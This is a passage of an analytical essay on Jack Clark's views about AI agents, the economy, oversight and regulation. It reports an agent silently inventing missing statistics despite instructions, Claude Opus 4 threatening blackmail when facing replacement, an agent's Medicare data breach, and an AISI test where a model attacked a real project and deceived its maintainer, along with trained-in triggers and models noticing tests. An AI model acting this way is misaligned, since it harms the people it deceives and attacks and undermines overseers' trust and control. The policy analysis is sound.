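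Ezra Klein made a related objection when he interviewed Clark for *How Quickly Will A.I. Agents Rip Through the Economy?* (The Ezra Klein Show, 24 February 2026). Klein said that his ideas come from doing the reading himself, and that a report from his producers is no substitute. He worried that people with agents would feel productive while spending their days absorbing mediocre reports. Clark answered that most people can manage only two to four hours of creative work a day, and that he gives Claude the chores around it, such as making sure every meeting in his calendar has a document attached. This is a good answer for calendar chores but a less convincing one for research reports, and Clark conceded that good taste comes partly from reading the original material.

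By June he was putting more emphasis on checking agents' work. He told Odd Lots that companies need a culture of reading what their agents actually did, and mentioned a colleague's presentation called "I Have Locked the Doors and We Are Reading Transcripts". McCrory gave an example of why. He had asked Claude to download official statistics. When it couldn't get the figures from before 2019, it didn't tell him and filled them in from memory, although he had repeatedly told it not to. He noticed only because he knew enough to be suspicious.

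There is now good evidence that this problem is widespread in software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 companies that adopted coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events. Agents made coding more productive, but the companies' software output didn't rise to match. Reviews took longer and attracted more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. This is close to what the blogger predicted, and it limits how much a manager nerd can gain by adding more agents.

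METR got a more discouraging result with earlier tools. Between February and June 2025, it asked experienced developers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had substantially overestimated how much it would help them, which is a reason to be careful with Clark's estimate of a week per report.

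A second trial began that August, but developers' reluctance to work without AI undermined it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that some people refused to take part because they might have to work without AI. Between 30 and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. AI reduced task time by 18% among the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% among 47 new recruits, but both confidence intervals include zero. METR thinks the true benefit is probably larger, since the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing.

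METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November, people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast as those with the older Opus 4.6, matching in about 4.4 hours what the others achieved in eight. Because the pilot had no group working without AI, it can't settle the argument over the 2025 result, but it suggests that results from early 2025 are a poor guide to the tools people use now.

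### The parallel world

Clark worried that these gains would go to relatively few people. He had told Cowen that AI would greatly increase the advantage of top performers in many industries. In his December 2025 essay, he took this further and forecast a parallel world by the following summer.

He expected the separation to be more than a feeling. He likened the coming "AI economy" to cryptocurrency, which had evolved oddly fast compared with the rest of the digital economy, but said that AI already touched far more of ordinary life. People would win and lose great fortunes, and agents would trade with each other and use websites made only for agents. Most people would notice little besides data centres, shortages of chips and power, and some strange billboards in San Francisco.

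The fast sector appeared when Clark had expected it to. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue went from $9 billion in December 2025 to nearly $20 billion in March 2026, according to The Ringer's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It's Building It Anyway* (2026). Most of the economy was moving much more slowly. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that most firms were using AI lightly or not at all. Furman told Feng that perhaps 10% of firms had worked out how to get large productivity gains from it.

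Clark evidently felt that he lived in a parallel world, though nobody seems to have measured whether frontier users in general felt the same. In June, Joe Weisenthal of Odd Lots asked him why life still felt so normal. Clark replied that the economy is very big and takes a lot to move. He then said that some of his colleagues no longer programmed at all, and that he couldn't reconcile this with the world staying normal for long.

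Access to AI also separates the two worlds, along with the curiosity and free time that Clark's essay emphasised. The blogger thinkingaides paid $100 a month for Claude and still used abbreviations to stay within Anthropic's weekly limits, a problem that Clark, as an Anthropic co-founder, is unlikely to have.

### Entry-level jobs

Amodei has said that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. Asked about this on The Ezra Klein Show, Clark agreed only that AI would touch most of those jobs. He guessed that unemployment among college graduates in three years would be "higher, but not by much", because growth would create jobs that nobody could yet predict. He suggested that some people would run tiny businesses with agents doing the administration.

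He was gloomier about junior hiring at his own company. He told Klein that experienced people had become more valuable to Anthropic and that the value of junior people was "a bit more dubious". By June he was describing Anthropic's hiring as a barbell, with more senior staff at one end and young people who had grown up with AI at the other. Some teams were hiring slightly fewer young people than before. Klein pointed out that if many companies do this, it's hard to see where the next generation of senior staff will come from.

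Clark proposed helping people who lose their jobs with longer unemployment benefits in the hardest-hit occupations, apprenticeships and, in more extreme cases, subsidised jobs and much larger social programmes. He argued that time to look for a suitable job helps displaced workers most. Klein found the answer depressing. He said that retraining has a poor record and that extra time helps people wait out a temporary shock, whereas AI would keep improving while they looked.

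Clark replied that rapid growth would pay for more ambitious measures. His answer depends heavily on which end of his growth forecast comes true. Compared with 2.2% growth, 3% growth would add roughly $270 billion of output in the first year to an economy of about $34 trillion, and 5% growth would add about $950 billion. The government would collect only part of either sum. The modest growth Clark thought likely in 2025 may not be enough to fund the largest programmes he had in mind in 2026.

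### Jobs and output so far

The clearest sign of trouble is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records and found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The paper was revised in August 2026, and *Young People's Predicament Is More Than a Harder Job Search* (Leng Mou, 2026) reports that on a simpler measure the gap had widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. Most of the gap came from companies hiring less rather than from layoffs.

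The 19% is relative to young people in less exposed jobs, so it doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs to AI. The gap shrinks after adjusting for education, and some of it predates wide use of generative AI.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both findings can be true if graduates who can't get into software or marketing take other work. That would fit Clark's guess to Klein, though the period it covers won't end for more than two years.

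Economists disagree more about productivity. In February, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) relayed the case that AI was starting to raise productivity, after productivity growth doubled in 2025. Carollo and colleagues think the improvement comes mostly from causes that predate generative AI. Furman credits AI with perhaps half a percentage point of productivity growth in total since 2019. In November he wrote that the signs of a gain were "debatable and not large".

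So far AI has helped the economy more through the money spent on it than through the work it does. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate what would have happened without the boom in data centres. Spending on them and their equipment has reached about $840 billion a year, but it has raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because the United States imports most of the equipment. Including the accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to 0.6%. These figures measure the increase in the size of the economy since mid-2024, not in its annual growth rate, and they exclude any productivity gains, so they can't be used to test Clark's 3 to 5%. The present effect does depend heavily on investors. If the boom ended and the share gains disappeared, Furman's analysis suggests that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first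 year and a quarter of a point lower in the second.

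## What he argued about oversight and policy for agents

Clark's views on regulation are older than most of his views on agents. In *AI Safety and Corporate Power*, a speech to the United Nations Security Council on 18 July 2023, he argued that the world could not leave AI development solely to companies. He warned that people could misuse AI systems, since a system that helps with biology may also help somebody build a biological weapon. He also warned that the systems were unpredictable. He compared AI companies to people building engines without understanding combustion, and said a system might behave badly after release in ways no laboratory test had revealed.

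Clark wanted governments to be able to test AI systems for themselves. There were no standards for testing the most advanced ones, so companies knew much more about their products than the officials who might regulate them. He warned that without investment in testing, the world risked regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. The White House's AI adviser accused Clark's company of regulatory capture two years later.

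Clark also suggested thinking of AI as a form of human labour that people can buy and sell at the speed of a computer. He argued that AI should have to pass tests and prove itself on the job, as soldiers and emergency workers do. The comparison fits agents better than the chatbots of 2023, because an agent can act before anybody reads its output. An agent's actions depend on the tools and permissions its user gives it and on what it comes across during the task, so a test before release can't cover everything it might do.

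### Agents that nobody owns

On Conversations with Tyler in March 2025, Tyler Cowen asked Clark about agents that, unlike most workers, have no employer to answer for their mistakes. Somebody might build one anonymously, or a philanthropist might build one, disown it and send it to a country with very little law. Cowen supposed that 98% of what such an agent does helps people and some of the rest goes wrong. He asked whether a victim could sue the agent and where the money would come from.

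Clark expected agents to gain some independence, including the ability to trade. But he cited an old IBM rule that only people, not computers, can be accountable for a decision, and he concluded that wholly independent agents whose decisions affect people would pose a very hard legal problem. He admitted that he was dodging the question because he had no answer.

Cowen proposed a separate legal system for agents, with laws that AI systems might write themselves. An independent agent would need some capital of its own, or somebody would hunt it down and shut it off. He wanted to keep such cases out of ordinary liability law because he feared that somebody could otherwise sue Anthropic in 30 years over an agent distantly descended from one of its models.

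A capital requirement protects victims only if it is large. An agent with $10,000 that does $1 million of damage can pay for only 1% of it, but a requirement of $1 million would rule out most charitable agents. Insurance might help, because if one agent in a thousand does that much damage each year, an insurer could cover each agent for a little over $1,000. But the insurer would need good records of how often agents cause damage to estimate the odds.

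Clark himself suggested controlling the resources that agents use and charging for them, which he called "the ultimate disincentive". Even an ownerless agent runs on somebody's computers, so the law could be applied to the company that runs them. This wouldn't help much if the computers were in Cowen's nearly lawless country. Clark also said that shutting agents down could be a serious wrong if they are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. He said the two ideas needed to be reconciled, but didn't explain how.

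The IBM rule suggests a simpler policy than either man proposed, which is to require a named person or company to answer for every agent. This would be hard to enforce, but Cowen's plan has the same problem, since somebody has to find an ownerless agent before shutting it off.

### Disclosure before liability

In the interview, Cowen asked how AI companies could behave better than the market required when so many of them were competing. Clark compared them to car makers selling mostly to teenagers, who ask how fast the car goes and whether it comes in red. Businesses with fleets ask about seat belts and accident rates, and he expected customers like these to make safety profitable for AI companies. When Cowen later asked how liability law should change to encourage this, Clark replied that he had thought less about liability than about what information the companies should give the public.

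Clark wanted a transparency regime, meaning rules that require AI companies to publish specified information about their systems, tests and effects. The companies had no common standard for disclosing what was in their systems or how they made them. Clark thought such a standard would also affect liability and negligence, and so change how companies behave. A court can more easily find a company careless if it knows what careful companies do.

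Cowen doubted that it would do much. Information may help people understand how a choice harms them, but it doesn't make them bear the harm to everyone else. He said that people know a lot about global warming, but few of them eat less meat.

Clark answered that information is more useful when everyone measures the same thing. Anthropic's Economic Index, which tracks the work people do with Claude, covers only one company. If every AI company published such figures and governments combined them with their own statistics, larger policy responses would become possible. He pointed out that measuring carbon dioxide in parts per million had helped redirect a great deal of capital.

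The climate example also supports Cowen. Scientists have measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, and it has risen from about 315 parts per million to more than 420. The measurements helped governments act, but many took decades to do so. Clark expected Nobel-level AI within two years, so he needed his remedy to work much faster.

In April 2025, Willison (2025) reposted a passage from Clark's item "DeepMind gazes into the AGI future". Clark asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a paper on the long-term problems of its vehicles, including "Car as an adversary". Ford explains that it can't rule out a car deciding to run over crowds of people, and calls this a long-term research challenge. The comparison is funny because AI companies do say this sort of thing about products they keep selling. It also points to the main weakness of transparency, Clark's remedy, since the imaginary Ford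 is open about the danger and still makes its cars faster.

### From voluntary to compulsory disclosure

In June 2025 Clark told the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party that AI systems can take actions their creators did not intend (Clark, 2025, *Testimony of Jack Clark*). He described a test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. Emails implied that the company would soon replace the model and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In some runs, Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark said that models from every major AI company behaved similarly in tests, but that this was an extreme experiment and nobody had yet seen such behaviour in the real world. He asked Congress to fund federal testing for such behaviour at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small government body that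 already tested Anthropic's models by agreement.

In the U.S. House of Representatives transcript *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), Representative Dunn asked whether he should worry about his computer turning on him. Clark told him not to, because AI companies researched this risk, published their results and increasingly worked with the government on the research. Dunn said he wasn't sure he felt a lot better. His doubt was reasonable, since no federal law required the companies to publish such results. Clark himself then said the country needed a culture in which companies would keep publishing them.

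A model can be trained to behave well until a particular phrase triggers something harmful. Clark also told Dunn he thought one of Anthropic's teams would need a month to check a single outside model for such a trigger.

Clark wanted a federal framework built on transparency and better security at AI companies. He warned that without one, an accident would lead to extreme overregulation. If Congress did nothing, he wanted the states to remain able to act. In *Questions for the Record* that September, Clark (2025) added that a person should stay involved in high-risk decisions in areas vital to public welfare.

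California's Senate Bill 53, which the governor signed at the end of September, imposes transparency requirements on AI developers and protects whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic was the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, and that Clark said it did so only because federal lawmakers had failed to make progress. He compared the disclosures to the labels on food, medicine and aircraft. He wasn't talking about agents in particular, and the comparison suits agents poorly because a label describes a product as it leaves the factory, while an agent's behaviour depends heavily on what its user connects it to.

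By October Clark wanted more than a culture of publishing. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) told people to force AI companies to share information about whatever the public was anxious about. He said people who feared for their jobs should demand economic data, and those worried about mental health or child safety should make companies monitor their platforms for harm and share the results. Those worried about misaligned systems, which pursue something other than what people want, should demand details about them.

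Clark thought experts should spend less time promoting their own scenarios and more time listening. One of his wife's relatives, a schoolteacher, had told him about a nightmare of being stuck in traffic, screaming at a robot car that would not move. Clark was sure a crisis would come, and he wanted a transparency regime in place beforehand, because politicians can use a public crisis to justify much more drastic measures.

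The demand about misalignment matters most for agents, but Clark didn't say how soon a company should report a problem, to whom, or who would check the report.

### Sacks and regulatory capture

On 14 October David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, attacked Anthropic on X in response to a post in which Clark had shared the October speech (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Sacks accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also held it principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

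The insult has a serious argument behind it. If a law costs every AI company $2 million a year, one with revenue of $20 billion will barely notice, but a start-up with revenue of $4 million will lose half. A large company may therefore welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford, and frightening lawmakers is a good way to get them. It is easy to suspect Anthropic of this, because it designs alarming tests, publishes the results, and had offered its own transparency framework as a possible model for federal law.

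Clark called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas. He also argued for simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic's policies would hurt start-ups, because such rules would bind Anthropic and exempt small companies. Sacks could still reply that start-ups suffer if every state writes its own rules, or if lawmakers lower the thresholds later. Exemptions also create a safety risk with agents, since a tiny company can connect a powerful model to something dangerous.

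The charge of fear-mongering is harder to settle. Clark had been asking governments to test AI since 2023, and he took care to tell Congress that the blackmail came from an extreme experiment. He was less careful in October, when he said he was sure the pile of clothes was coming to life. Sacks was still criticizing Anthropic in August, when he compared Amodei's plans to the American offices that license drivers, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

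### What Anthropic can see

Forcing companies to publish what they know about agents helps only if they know a lot. Clark and 19 others wrote Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which shows how much one company could see. The researchers analysed Claude Code sessions and nearly a million individual actions by agents that customers had built on Claude.

In Claude Code, a typical stretch of work lasted about 45 seconds. Stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. New users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

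Anthropic concluded from a study that people move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It advised governments not to require approval of every action, which is compatible with Clark's written answer to Congress about high-risk decisions. The advice is sensible, since someone who has to click "yes" hundreds of times will soon stop reading. But more interruptions are weak evidence of good supervision. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, as the researchers acknowledge, and the study doesn't establish whether people interrupt at the right moments.

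About 80% of actions by customers' agents came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved somehow, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000 in the sample, seemed irreversible. People seemed to be involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, where one might most want them, compared with 87% on the simplest. These estimates of human involvement are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected a person who wasn't there.

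Anthropic could see a customer's separate requests but could not reliably link them into one task, and it often couldn't tell a real action from a test. Even if a law made the company publish everything it knew, the public would learn only part of what these agents do. For the public to learn the rest, the businesses that run the agents would have to report as well, but Clark's October demands were aimed at AI companies.

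### Two incidents in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

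At the 2025 hearing, Clark encouraged companies to continue sharing incident reports voluntarily. The Medicare case is a good argument for his later view that somebody should force them to. It also makes the gaps in his October demands look more serious. A company could publish full details of a misbehaving agent and still not tell the victim for three months, unless the rules set a deadline and say who must be told first.

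The other incident happened during a government test, the kind of oversight Clark had asked for at the United Nations. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July test in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project and used deception to pressure its maintainer. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. The institute says no harm resulted.

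When the researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when they asked it separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. This is strong evidence that agents should be tested on what they do as well as what they say. Such tests also need care, because an experiment with a live internet connection can affect people who never agreed to take part.

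Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output also more often included statements that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Disclosure worked fairly well in this case. The institute published its findings, and Anthropic published an assessment that called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

### A brake pedal

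In 2025, Clark favoured domestic policies that would have given people more information about AI without necessarily slowing its development. At the June hearing, he said he had so far seen no trade-off between safety and speed, and compared safety research to the airbags that help to sell cars. By 2026, he was arguing for the ability to slow AI development down.

In May he told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that rival countries would have to find ways to talk about AI, as nuclear rivals did during the Cold War. The Anthropic Institute, a research group he heads, was asking whether companies and governments might use "dials" to slow the spread of AI in particular sectors.

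The following month, in the Anthropic essay on AI that builds its own successors, Clark and Marina Favaro called for an option to slow or pause frontier development itself. Clark told BBC Newsnight that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal", according to The News International's *Anthropic’s Jack Clark calls for ability to slow down AI progression* (2026). MyJoyOnline reports that he said in the same interview the world would eventually need new regulations to be confident in these systems.

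Slowing down is a collective action problem. Every company might be happier if they all slowed down, but a company that did so alone would lose its position. Favaro and Clark thought that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in the lead and achieve much less than a joint one. A meaningful pause would need several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Each would also need to verify that the others had stopped, which would be harder than it was with nuclear weapons because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses equipment with many other purposes.

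Clark had been much more doubtful about such agreements in March 2025. When Cowen said that countries would reach no meaningful agreement on the hard parts of AI, Clark said he 90% agreed. He thought there was some chance of a non-proliferation deal that included the United States and China, but that mutual inspection would be very hard among rivals. The 2026 essay depends on something close to mutual inspection. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a precedent, but acknowledges that the world took decades to build such arrangements and doesn't have that long this time.

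Some critics reject the premise that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) cites the group's own research disputing it. Others distrust Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) notes that the proposal came days after the company filed confidentially to go public, and that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing".

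Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. While nobody can verify a slowdown or pause, that promise commits the company to little, so it is poor evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic's reaction to an executive order from President Trump may be better evidence. According to The News International, the company welcomed the order, which avoided making government safety tests mandatory. Clark had been asking governments to build up their capacity for such tests since 2023, and the United States could require them without any other country's agreement.
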